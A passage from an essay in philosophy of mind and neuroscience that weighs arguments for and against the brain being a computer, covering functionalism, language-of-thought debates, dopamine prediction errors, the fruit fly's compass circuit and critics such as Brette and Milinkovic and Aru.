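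The conclusion follows, but it concerns only what mental states are not. Functionalism needs the further premise that the different cases have their function in common, and the claim that the mind is computation needs the premise that these functions are computations. A mousetrap is defined by what it does and can be made from many materials, but it doesn't compute. For this reason, Piccinini treats functionalism and the computation claim as logically independent.

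Critics have also attacked the premise that mental states are multiply realisable. The American philosopher David Lewis replied that the brain-state theory can allow for differences between species. A lottery has only one winning number, but it can be 03 one week and 61 the next. Similarly, pain may be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Scientists already accept identities of this sort, since temperature is one thing in a gas and something else in a plasma. Lewis's reply defends the brain-state theory within each species, but it doesn't explain what human pain and mollusc pain share that makes both pain, a question functionalists do answer.

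William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale suspected that the argument relies on describing minds in less detail than brains. "Pain" is a very rough description. If we described brains just as roughly, a human's and an octopus's might have as much in common as their pains do. If we described the pains in as much detail as the brains, the pains would differ too.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, makes the more damaging point that a function limits what can perform it. A mousetrap can easily be made from different materials because it has one simple job. Neurons do much more than fire spikes. They respond to nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through the tissue, and to signals from astrocytes, cells that help to regulate synapses. The brain's handling of information is also closely tied to its metabolism. Anything that took over a neuron's whole role would have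 to do all this at the right speed, and perhaps few materials could. The fact that a chess machine can show its move on a screen or speak it aloud does not answer this objection, because varying the form of the output does not show that the process behind it can vary too.

Cao's argument concerns the full range of states in a living brain, and she is more optimistic about reproducing narrow abilities in other ways. Multiple realisability is the main support for the sufficiency claim, that the right computation is enough for a mind whatever the material. That support is much weaker if hardly any other material could have the brain's organisation. Her argument does not affect the compensation claim, because a machine may match a brain's performance without sharing its organisation.

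Putnam himself eventually used multiple realisability against functionalism. He argued that two systems can be in the same mental state while in different computational states, so the mental state cannot be identical to any single computational state.

### How thoughts respect their meaning

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor started from a puzzle about reasoning. Someone who believes that greenhouse gases cause global warming, and then learns that methane is a greenhouse gas, will tend to conclude that methane causes global warming. The conclusion follows from what the two beliefs mean. But beliefs are presumably physical states of the brain, and what a physical state causes depends on properties like shape and voltage, so it is not obvious how a brain state's meaning could affect what happens next.

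Fodor's solution came from logic. One logical rule is "from 'Every X is a Y' and 'Every Y is a Z', write 'Every X is a Z'". A clerk can apply it without knowing what the words mean, by looking only at their positions. Yet if the first two sentences are true, the third must be too. The philosopher John Haugeland summarized the idea as "if you take care of syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". A physical device can follow the rule because it only has to respond to the form of the sentences.

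We can put the argument in three steps:

1. Thoughts cause other thoughts, and actions, in ways that respect what the thoughts mean.
2. The best explanation of how a physical system could do this is that it computes with symbols whose structure reflects their meaning.
3. Therefore, thinking is probably computation with such symbols.

Fodor called the system of symbols the language of thought. In his account, believing that Andrea owns a windmill and hoping that she does both consist of having a mental sentence with that content, but the sentence plays a different role in the brain in each case.

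In 1988, Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a language of thought explains two further facts about thinking. The first is that thought is productive, meaning that we can combine a limited stock of ideas into new thoughts without any fixed limit. A person can think of being their mother's child, their grandmother's grandchild, their great-grandmother's great-grandchild and so on. A language of thought makes this possible because a rule for building sentences can be applied to its own results again and again. The second is that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that Yael loves Ali can also think that Ali loves Yael. A language of thought explains this because YAEL LOVES ALI and ALI LOVES YAEL are built from the same three mental words.

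This argument for the computation claim is more direct than Putnam's because it gives computation a specific role in the mind. It is also an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. Colombo and Piccinini add that we should not take productivity and systematicity for granted. Nobody has had infinitely many thoughts, and most people lose track after a few "greats". The claim that thought is productive without limit therefore depends on attributing the actual limits to memory and attention.

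The argument gives much less support to the sufficiency claim. Rules that depend only on the form of symbols can preserve truth, but they do not explain how the symbols came to be about methane or Yael. Piccinini reports that most supporters of the computation claim accept that they need a separate explanation of this.

### Networks without a language of thought

Connectionists explain thinking with networks of simple units, somewhat like those of McCulloch and Pitts, that learn their weights from examples. A training procedure compares the network's output with the right answer for many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If the units' output varies smoothly, this procedure can find weights that compute exclusive-or, without anyone choosing them. Nobody writes symbols or rules of grammar into the network, and many connectionists think it doesn't need them.

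Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that networks were at best a way of implementing a symbol system. On this view, a network would be a poor model of thought if it could not combine ideas systematically. If it could, it would only show how a brain might run the language of thought, much as studying transistors shows how a laptop runs a spreadsheet.

Modern language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, have made this dispute easier to investigate. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, cite work that reconstructed parse trees, diagrams of how a sentence's words group into phrases, from the internal states of such models. Later research suggests that these structures help cause the models' grammatical behaviour. Fodor's side can welcome this result because the networks may have come to implement structures that linguists had already proposed.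 Connectionists can point out that the networks learned the structures from examples, and that the structures may differ from those in the classical theory.

McGrath and Russin object to the word "merely". They compare studying the mind to watching chess without knowing the rules. Chess is multiply realisable, so people could play it with coconuts in the sand. But if a spectator saw that the front-row pieces in an ordinary set all had the same size and shape, that would be a good clue that they moved the same way. Likewise, the physical details of a particular network or brain can help us work out what it is doing, even if other systems do the same thing differently.

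They also think that Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on two meanings of "implementation". In the strict sense, we know every rule in advance and only need to find a device that follows them, so we can learn nothing about the rules from the device. Psychologists have no such complete rules for thinking, so they can call a network an implementation only in a looser sense, which leaves open that the network may well show that the theory it implements needs revision.

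The success of trained networks weakens the case for a language of thought by offering a serious rival explanation. It also weakens an argument from human flexibility, which Piccinini in 2009 called one of the most powerful. People can learn an indefinite range of tasks, and the only well-developed explanation then was that they run different instructions for different tasks, as a digital computer does. But a language model can now translate, summarise and write programs with a single set of learned weights.

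Neither development counts against the claim that the mind is computation, since the artificial networks compute too. Most connectionists accept the claim but disagree with Fodor about what kind of computation thought is. A minority hold that the brain's networks produce behaviour by a process other than computation, and the performance of networks on digital chips cannot disprove this view.

### The success of artificial intelligence

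Colombo and Piccinini see artificial intelligence as another reason to believe the computational theory of mind. If minds are computing systems, it should be possible to build artificial ones that do what minds do, or something equivalent. Engineers have built computers that play games at a superhuman level and hold conversations that would take considerable intelligence in a person. Colombo and Piccinini conclude that there must be something right about the theory.

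If a machine does a task by computing, then computing is one way to do it, but this doesn't prove that the brain does it that way. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, but birds do not have jet engines. A laptop and a pupil both get 1,564 for 23 × 68, even though the laptop shifts binary digits and the pupil recalls times tables.

The argument is stronger as a claim about probability. The less likely artificial intelligence would have been to succeed if brains did not compute, the more its success should raise our confidence that they do. Suppose we start at 50% confidence and think this success was 90% likely if brains compute. Our confidence should then rise to 90% if we think the success was 10% likely otherwise, but only to 60% if we think it was 60% likely otherwise.

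There are good reasons to prefer something like the higher figure. Engineers may use any method that works, and Colombo and Piccinini themselves note that most researchers in the field are not very concerned with whether their systems resemble biological ones. The argument would be stronger if the machines also went through the same steps as the brain, but we can only find out whether they do by measuring brains.

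The psychologist Gary Marcus also compares brains with flying machines. In *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (Marcus, 2015), he observes that aeroplanes do not fly like birds but are subject to the same lift and drag, and argues that brains are likewise not exempt from the laws of computation. He is probably right, but the same is true of a storm, which does not compute anything, so the argument does not show that the brain is a computer.

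Artificial intelligence supports the simulation claim far better, since each new ability shortens the list of things that computers might be unable to do. It supports the compensation claim for the same reason, because a machine's success at a task doesn't depend on whether the brain computes. It provides little support for the sufficiency claim about consciousness, because fluent conversation, though evidence of intelligence, may not be evidence of experience.

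### Miłkowski on the popular objections

In *Objections to Computationalism*, the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski argues that most objections to the claim that the mind is computation attack something its defenders don't believe. He responds to the objections one at a time, including the familiar one that the brain has no software. He answers the objection that computers only crunch numbers by pointing out that they also control printers and missiles.

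The psychologist Robert Epstein argued that people cannot be computers because they remember a dollar bill only roughly, whereas a computer would store every detail. Miłkowski points out that computers often discard detail too, as when they store images as JPEGs to save space. Other critics object that thinking happens in real time, while a Turing machine has steps but no clock. Miłkowski replies that this confuses a mathematical model with a machine, since every physical computer takes time to run.

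He is just as impatient with the argument that the mind is not a computer because people can do something computers never will. For years, the example was winning at chess. He thinks common sense is the most plausible example left, and notes that machines are acquiring more of it. He grants that some objections have succeeded against stronger theories, including the theory that manipulating symbols is enough to give them meaning. But he thinks those objections show that a mind needs something besides computation, not that it can do without computation.

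Miłkowski is right about the objections he lists, but he succeeds partly because he defends a very modest claim. Some psychologists say that animals do not process information and simply pick it up from their surroundings. He replies by defining information so broadly that anything able to vary can carry it, and he accepts that all physical causes then process information. Brains process information under this definition, but so do ordinary objects such as kettles.

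In *More Than a Metaphor*, an essay for the Copernicus Festival, Miłkowski sets a stricter test. He says that a flexible, complex brain that can process information is a computer only if its internal structure also corresponds to a particular model of computation, and only if it has that structure because it serves to process information, perhaps as a result of natural selection. He then writes that the only way to refute the theory is to show that the brain does not process information at all. But by his stricter test, showing that the brain's structure fits no model of computation would also refute the theory, even if the brain does process information.

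## What computations have been found in brains?

To show that the brain computes in more than the broadest sense, neuroscientists have to name a particular computation and find the tissue that does it. They have come closest with a learning signal in the midbrain and a compass in the fruit fly. In the mouse visual cortex, they can predict what neurons will do much better than they can explain what the neurons compute.

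### Dopamine and prediction error

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin discovered an effect in rats called blocking. If food always follows a light, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If a sound then accompanies the light and food still follows, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food. Blocking led psychologists to think that animals learn from prediction errors, the differences between what they expect and what they get. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this idea into an algorithm called temporal difference learning. Engineers later used the algorithm to train programs that played backgammon and chess at master level (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*).

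The algorithm keeps an estimate, V, of the reward still to come. At each time step t, it calculates an error, δ:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at that step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The error is positive when things go better than predicted and negative when they go worse. The algorithm then changes its prediction by the error times a fixed fraction called the learning rate.

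Suppose a light comes on and a drop of juice, worth 1, follows one step later. The learning rate is 0.1 and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Nothing predicts the light, so when it comes on, the predicted reward jumps from 0 to V, which produces an error of V. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 − V.

| Trial | V at the start | Error at the light | Error at the juice | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
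| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.729 | 0.344 |
| 5 | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.656 | 0.410 |

By the fifth trial, about a third of the error has moved from the juice to the light, and after fifty trials, more than 99% has. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error at the time it was due is close to −1.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this algorithm with recordings from single neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical that affects learning and motivation. In one task, a monkey got juice for touching a lever after a small light appeared. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light instead. When no juice came, their firing fell below its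 normal rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light. If the juice came half a second early or late, they again fired a burst just after it. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons showed these responses.

The algorithm can match this timing only if it tracks how long ago the light came on. Schultz and colleagues gave their model a separate signal for every time step after the light, and acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain might do the same.

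Later experiments manipulated the neurons. Dudhabhate and Costa describe one in which Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking procedure in rats, but used light to activate dopamine neurons they had genetically altered to respond to it. This artificial error signal caused the rats to learn about the second cue, which they would normally have ignored. Other researchers found that briefly silencing dopamine neurons had the same effect as a disappointing outcome.

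In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for where the subtraction happens. They stimulated neurons in the nucleus accumbens of untrained mice, where activity resembles the prediction V, and measured the dopamine that followed. If the circuit computes how its input changes over time, a sudden start should cause a burst of dopamine, a sudden stop should cause a dip, and an input that starts high and slowly fades should cause a burst and then a long dip. They observed all three responses. A model with a single subtraction step accounted for 81% of the variation in data it had not been fitted to, and extra steps did not improve it. The circuit's discount factor was about 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away would count for roughly half as much as an immediate one. An earlier estimate from mice performing a task was 0.56,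 although another was about 0.9.

Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in people. In *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, they measured dopamine in the lining of the nose in healthy volunteers. As the volunteers learned, the dopamine peaks moved from the reward to the cue that predicted it.

### Challenges to the dopamine theory

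*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports that mice did not learn more when given more pairings of cue and reward in an hour. This conflicts with temporal difference learning, which proceeds trial by trial, so more pairings should mean more learning. Thirsty mice heard a tone before getting sugar water, with a gap of either one minute or ten minutes between trials. Mice with one-minute gaps took 94 trials on average to learn what the tone meant, and mice with ten-minute gaps took 8.8. Both groups needed about the same total time, so nine out of every ten trials in the one-minute group had apparently added nothing. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern. The relationship between gap length and trials needed held for gaps from 30 seconds to ten minutes but weakened at an hour, when mice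 needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

The temporal difference model that Burke and colleagues tested did not reproduce this result, and came close only when they adjusted its learning rate by hand to fit the gaps. They prefer a backward-looking model that, each time a reward arrives, updates its estimate of how often the tone comes before a reward, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often a reward follows the tone. For example, if a tone precedes every reward but tones are twice as common as rewards, the chance that a reward will follow a tone is 1 × ½ = 50%.

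Qian and colleagues found evidence for the forward-looking view. Extra rewards weakened a learned association more when they arrived without warning than when another cue signaled them. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* offers a different explanation, that animals may come to treat two cues for the same reward as equivalent, which would protect the original association.

Some dopamine signals have little to do with reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats learning that one neutral cue followed another, and found that dopamine tracked errors in predicting cues with no value (*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*). Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) reported a dopamine signal for errors in predicting actions (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching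 signal*). Dudhabhate and Costa write that many dopamine neurons do not fit the original theory, and they expect researchers either to improve it significantly or to abandon it.

These disputes are mostly about which computation dopamine neurons take part in. The rival theories are algorithms too, so the neurons would be taking part in a computation whichever theory was right. But this is partly because researchers have compared algorithms only with other algorithms, which cannot produce evidence against computation. The experiments that create or remove an error signal are better evidence for computation, because they might have shown that changing the signal had no effect on learning.

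### The fruit fly's compass

The ellipsoid body is a ring-shaped structure near the centre of a fruit fly's brain. The neurons around it act as a compass. At any moment, the neurons in one part of the ring are the most active, and this "bump" of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, the bump stays in place when the fly stops moving and follows the fly's turns even in darkness, so it cannot simply be a response to what the fly sees.

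Theorists had proposed networks like this decades earlier to explain similar cells in mammals. In these networks, which they called ring attractors, neurons excite their neighbours and inhibit the rest, so the activity settles into a single bump that can rest anywhere on the ring. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes how a second group of neurons, which signals the fly's turning speed, moves the bump around the ring. If a fly turns at 90° per second for half a second, the bump should move 45°, an eighth of the way around. The circuit adds up speed over time to get an angle, a computation called integration.

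In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025) moved the bump artificially. They genetically altered the turning-speed neurons of four flies to respond to ATP, a molecule that cells use as fuel, and puffed ATP onto them. The bump jumped to a new position, although the fly had not turned. The fly then usually corrected this error in its compass by turning in the direction that would move the bump back, and in 40% of trials the bump returned to where it had started. A neuron that controls steering often fired a burst just before the turn. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already described a circuit that could produce such corrections by comparing the fly's heading with the direction in which it is trying to go.

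### Adding vectors in the fly brain

A fly in a crosswind does not travel the way it is facing. In *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022) found neurons that track the fly's direction of travel relative to the outside world, and worked out how the brain calculates it. Four groups of neurons measure how much of the fly's movement is towards its front left, front right, back left and back right. Each group represents its measurement as a vector, using a wave of activity across a row of cells. The height of the wave gives the vector's length, and the position of its peak gives the angle.

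Suppose the fly is facing 30° clockwise from the sun and the wind is carrying it directly to its right. If its speed is 1, its movement has a component of about 0.71 towards the front right and the same towards the back right. These directions are 45° and 135° clockwise from its head, or 75° and 165° clockwise from the sun. When the two waves reach the next layer of cells, they add together:

0.71 cos(θ − 75°) + 0.71 cos(θ − 165°) ≈ cos(θ − 120°)

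In this formula, θ is a cell's position in the row, expressed as an angle. The combined wave peaks at 120°, the correct direction for a fly moving at 90° to a heading of 30°. The other two groups contribute nothing in this idealised case. *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* explains that two groups would be enough if neurons could send negative signals. Because they cannot, the circuit needs a separate group for each direction along an axis.

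The wiring sets the angles. The fibres that carry the waves are offset to one side by about an eighth of the row, which shifts each wave by 45°. For the two backward directions, the receiving cells carry the signal across another half of the row, which adds 180°.

Lyu and colleagues tested this account by showing tethered flies moving dots that simulated travel in six directions. They measured the heights of the four waves and calculated their sum, which closely matched the position of the travel signal even though the calculation had no adjustable numbers. When they silenced the compass neurons, cells downstream of the circuit still produced a bump, but it no longer followed a landmark as the fly turned.

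The positions and heights of these waves vary continuously, so the circuit is more like an analogue computer than a digital one. It may also be a modest example of multiple realisability. Mitchell and Webb (2026), in *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, derived five rules from the fly's steering circuit and simulated other circuits that obey them. The rules allow a lot of variation, which suggests that different insects could do the same job with different wiring.

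### How a compass differs from a storm

The hypothesis about the fly is that the position of the bump stands for the fly's heading and that other neurons use it to steer. A weather program also uses equations to predict a physical system, but nobody thinks that the storm is solving them, because air pressure in a storm does not stand for anything else and no part of the storm uses it as a measurement.

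Moving the bump tests this hypothesis. If the bump were only a by-product of turning, moving it would not change where the fly went. Instead, the fly turns in the direction that would correct the false heading, which makes little sense unless the bump stands for a heading. The direction matters because an effect alone would not show that the bump stands for anything, just as heating the air changes a storm without the air's temperature representing something. Recording a match between neurons and the outside world would be much weaker evidence, as the neuroscientist Romain Brette has argued about neural codes in general.

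The compass therefore meets several of the conditions philosophers have proposed for computation. It behaves as the computation requires even in a situation that would not normally arise, which is Chalmers's condition, and it processes representations, which is Maley's. Searle could reply that nobody inside the fly reads the compass and that the steering neurons are only links in a chain of causes. The neurons are links in such a chain, but it is organised so that an angle represented in one part of the brain determines which way another part steers the fly. We need to know what the angle stands for to understand why the fly turns left and not right.

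### Predicting the visual cortex

In the visual cortex, researchers have mostly trained artificial networks to predict the activity of neurons before anyone knows what the neurons compute. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025), the largest such effort, used recordings from about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice watching videos. The network takes account of where the mouse is looking, whether it is running and how wide its pupils are. Its central part learned from more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. The researchers then kept that part fixed and adjusted the rest to fit new mice.

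They measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Neurons do not respond identically each time an animal sees the same video, so they divided this correlation by an estimate of the highest that any model could achieve, making 1 a perfect score. With less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse, the network reached a median score above 0.65 across that mouse's neurons. Models trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour of data to reach the same score. The network also predicted responses to moving dots and striped patterns better than those models did, although it had been trained only on natural videos.

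In another set of recordings, with less data, the median scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.76. Squaring these gives a rough estimate of the share of predictable variation the network captured, between about a third and three-fifths. Other studies analyze only some of the neurons they record. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reports recordings from 29,608 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex, but the analysis covers only the 14,504 that responded reliably to repeated images.

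These results support the simulation claim for a small piece of the brain. They are weaker evidence for the computation claim, because a network can predict what neurons do without going through the same steps. Wang and colleagues have some evidence that their network captures more than the neurons' activity, since its description of what each neuron responds to also helped predict the neuron's anatomical type and connections. Even so, the network's learned weights do not explain what the cortex is computing, and the network may be nearly as hard to understand as the tissue.

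### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 from early home computers. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

First they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining few hundred stopped some games but not others. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game needed and another did not, so it would be a mistake to conclude that some of them are specifically for Donkey Kong.

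They then looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as a neuroscientist might look for neurons that respond to brightness. They found several, but none had a direct role in setting the brightness. A search for patterns across the whole chip picked out its clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. But it did not reveal how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, which is what an engineering student would want to know.

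The chip is a computer, so these failures are no evidence that the brain isn't one. They show that researchers could find many neurons that seem to respond to something and still be wrong about what the brain is computing, or not know at all. Jonas and Kording suspect that more data alone would not help, since they had complete data about the chip.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also describes several limits of comparing the chip to a brain. Neurons are slower and far more varied than transistors, have many more inputs, and work in parallel on a much greater scale. The experiments that damaged the chip would have been more informative if it had been repeating one operation, because starting a game uses many operations at once. Most importantly, the paper acknowledges that a hypothesis about the chip's structure would be fairly easy to test if somebody had one.

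The theories used in the fly and dopamine studies, the ring attractor and temporal difference learning, both existed before anyone found neurons that seemed to match them. Both also predicted what would happen if someone interfered with those neurons. The microprocessor study is therefore a more serious problem for research that collects data first and hopes to find a computation in them than it is for these studies. The models of visual cortex are closer to that kind of research, although their predictions for new mice and new images are a much harder test than finding a correlation.

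### How much of the brain these findings cover

The well-understood cases cover very little of any brain. The compass neurons are one of a few dozen similar sets of cells in the central complex, which is one region of the fly's brain. The visual cortex study covered 135,000 of a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons, or about one in 500, and we can predict the activity of those neurons but not explain it. Dopamine reaches large parts of the brain, but in the original theory it carries a single number. Schultz and colleagues noted that such a signal cannot distinguish one kind of reward from another, and that an animal relying on it alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

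Jonas and Kording observed that, for most areas of the brain, researchers do not know how the output depends on the input. A complete wiring diagram would not be enough, because they would also need to know what each neuron does with its signals. The best-understood cases involve fairly simple abilities, such as keeping a heading or learning that a light predicts juice. Nobody has yet traced how a person's neurons carry out the reasoning from "methane is a greenhouse gas" to "methane causes global warming."

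## Do the differences between brains and computers count against the claim?

A laptop keeps time with a clock, stores data in one place and processes it in another, and runs programs that somebody wrote. A brain does none of these things, and many neuroscientists and philosophers conclude that it does not compute. Piccinini explains in *The Resilience of Computationalism* that such an objection must show both that brains have some feature and that nothing with that feature can compute. The first is usually easy to show, but the second is harder, because a slide rule computes without a clock, a separate memory or a program.

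Neurons often fire when nothing is stimulating them, and some critics have objected that this isn't computation, because a computation is a response to inputs. But a laptop's response to a keystroke depends partly on what is already in its memory. Piccinini admits that spontaneous firing may not be quite like stored data, and that we would need a more exact account of computation to decide how much the difference matters.

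### Signals that are neither digital nor analog

One of the oldest objections is that computers are digital and brains are not. The physiologist Ralph Gerard raised it at a conference in 1950, but only against McCulloch and Pitts's view that nerve cells work with 1s and 0s. The objection does not affect the broader claim that the brain computes, because a computation need not be digital. Nor does it show that the brain is an analog computer. Piccinini and Bahar (2013) argue in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* that the brain is neither a digital nor an analog computer.

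The position of each digit in a string matters. The binary numeral 10111 stands for 23, but 11101 stands for 29. Suppose a neuron fires in the first, third, fourth and fifth of five short intervals, and on another occasion in the first, second, third and fifth. It fires four times in both cases, and often only the firing rate, the number of spikes in a given time, affects what happens next. A sensory neuron typically fires faster when the stimulus is stronger. Sometimes the timing matters too. The brain locates a sound partly by the small difference in when spikes arrive from the two ears. Colombo and Piccinini point out that moving a single spike within a series makes little or no difference, whereas moving a digit can change the whole result. Neuroscientists have also found nothing in the brain that divides time into intervals like the five in this example.

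Spikes do not fit the usual definition of "analog" either. A firing rate can change gradually, but it is a rate of separate, all-or-none events, not a continuously varying quantity like a voltage. Piccinini and Bahar conclude that neural computation is a third kind of computation, which needs its own mathematical theory. In The Brains Blog's *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), Piccinini adds that some neural computations may turn out to be digital, or nearly so. He also largely agrees with Maley that the brain is analog in Maley's sense, in which larger quantities stand for larger numbers, so part of this disagreement is about what "analog" means.

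Evidence could still count against Piccinini and Bahar's position, even though they allow for a third kind of computation. They hold that neurons compute because the rules neurons follow depend on the rate and timing of spikes, which another material could reproduce. If those rules turned out to depend on the particular chemistry of the cells, neurons would not be computing in Piccinini and Bahar's sense.

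Romain Brette, a neuroscientist and longtime critic of the comparison with computers, objects to treating a firing rate as a state of the brain. In his summary of *The brain, in theory*, he describes spikes as actions and a firing rate as only a rate of events. An observer can always calculate such a rate, but this does not show that the rate causes anything. The warning is fair, but the number of spikes does have some effect on a receiving neuron. The neuron's membrane holds electric charge for several milliseconds, so its response depends on how many spikes arrive within that time, whether or not anyone measures them.

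Continuous quantities also raise a doubt about the simulation claim. A digital computer stores numbers with finite precision, and in a chaotic system a tiny rounding error can grow until the simulation no longer matches the original. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) discusses this as an argument about consciousness and replies that a digital machine might still capture what matters. The reply is easier to defend for intelligence, because a simulated brain might make a different joke from the original and still be just as funny. The original might also have made a different joke if it had been very slightly warmer.

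Other critics emphasise the brain's chemistry. The philosopher Dorothea Olkowski argues in *The brain is not a computer* that the brain's signalling is too chemically complex, too slow and too involved with the rest of the body to reduce to yes-or-no logic. But a slide rule computes without yes-or-no logic, and a clerk with an abacus computes slowly. Piccinini adds that some researchers are building computers out of DNA, and that we can treat many hormones as inputs from the body. Some processes inside a computer also aren't part of its computation. A laptop regulates its temperature, for example, but that isn't a step in calculating a spreadsheet. A critic would have to show that the brain's chemical signals do not compute, and also that they are responsible for what neuroscientists explain by computation.

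### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru agree that brains compute, but think that ordinary digital computers do something very different, a view they call biological computationalism. In an article that SciTechDaily republished, they say that the brain's computation is hybrid, meaning that discrete events and continuous processes keep affecting each other. For example, a spike changes the voltages and chemical concentrations around a neuron, and these affect when the next spike comes.

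Milinkovic and Aru also say that nobody can separate the brain's levels the way an engineer separates software from hardware. A programmer can ignore the transistors in a laptop because the designers made sure small variations in them would not change the result. In the brain, they say, changing the physical details changes the computation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the range of processes they have in mind, from ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms into a neuron, to rhythms across the whole brain.

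The last feature is that the brain's computation is metabolically grounded. The brain has a strict energy budget, which affects what it can represent and how it learns. Milinkovic and Aru think the close connection between levels is a way to save energy.

Milinkovic and Aru's slogan is that "the algorithm is the substrate". If that is literally true, then by Piccinini's definition the brain does not compute, because the definition requires a rule that could be implemented in another material. But they also say that a machine made of something else could have all these features. The algorithm would then depend on a certain kind of physical organisation, not on living cells as such. This resembles Cao's argument that few materials could take over a neuron's whole role, and it is compatible with the computation claim.

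Some evidence suggests that the brain's levels are less tightly connected than Milinkovic and Aru say. Colombo and Piccinini describe neural systems as robust and cite work by Eve Marder and Jean-Marc Goaillard on how neurons can maintain similar patterns of activity even though their ion channels differ considerably. If they can, a change at the lowest level does not always alter what the circuit does. Nobody designed this tolerance into the brain, but engineers rely on the same kind when they ignore small differences between transistors.

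*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) likewise argues that the usual computational descriptions leave out how metabolism constrains and regulates neurons. That is true, but a description of a phone's software also leaves out how the phone slows down when its battery is low. The omission is serious only if an energy shortage changes what the brain works out, not just how fast it does so.

Milinkovic and Aru are mainly interested in consciousness. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that they have not yet shown why consciousness requires these features, which might just be how biology happens to produce it. Milinkovic and Aru make a weaker claim about intelligence. They accept that digital systems may become more capable, but say that capability alone is not what matters to them. Someone could therefore accept both biological computationalism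 and the compensation claim.

### Who programs a brain?

In *The Brain, In Theory*, Brette (2026) argues that the brain is not a biological computer because nobody engineered it. Engineers use knowledge to build something for a purpose, according to a plan, whereas evolution has none of these.

In *Brains as Computers* (Brette, 2022), Brette defines a computer as a programmable machine, and programming as setting out instructions with a goal in mind. He recalls that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed the brain was literally a computer because he also believed that a separate mind programmed it. Anyone who rejects such a mind but still calls the brain a computer has to find another programmer. Brette argues that evolution cannot be the programmer, since the genome contains no map of the brain. Genes specify proteins and constrain how an embryo develops, and natural selection acts on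 random changes in the result. The brain does not program itself either, because its synapses change by particular processes, not in whatever way would be useful. A cat, for example, cannot rewire itself to play chess.

He then turns to McCulloch and Pitts's proof that a network of simple units can carry out any logical operation. The network can do so only if someone chooses the right weights. For example, we had to reduce both weights of the earlier OR unit from 2 to 1 to turn it into an AND unit. Brette compares this with a disorganised pile of transistors, which is not a computer even though it could compute anything if someone wired it up properly. The weights are parameters in the model, so they stay fixed while it runs, but they are variables in the brain, because synapses keep changing as part of the process that the model is supposed to describe.

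The argument about programming is sound, but it bears more on whether to call the brain a "computer" than on whether the brain computes, since most Turing machines are not programmable either. Brette himself says this is why defenders of the theory usually discuss whether the brain computes.

His point about variables is more interesting, because it is not obvious that a machine whose parts keep changing can follow a fixed rule. Suppose a unit fires when its input reaches 1. Its only connection has a weight of 0.8, and each signal that arrives strengthens the connection by 0.1 for the next one. The first signal contributes 0.8, the second 0.9 and the third 1.0, so the unit first fires at the third signal. We seem to have three different units if we treat the weight as a setting, but if we count it as part of the unit's state, there is one unit that follows the same rule throughout and detects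 when three signals have arrived. In temporal difference learning, too, the prediction V changes on every trial while the rule for changing it stays the same.

Trained networks are a good test of Brette's distinction. Engineers choose a network's layout, its training examples and how to measure its errors, but they do not choose each weight. The training procedure changes the weights according to a rule, so they are variables in Brette's sense during training, and the network is still computing. In most language models, the weights then stay fixed while people use the model. This differs from the brain, but engineers could remove the difference by letting the network keep learning, and it would still be computing.

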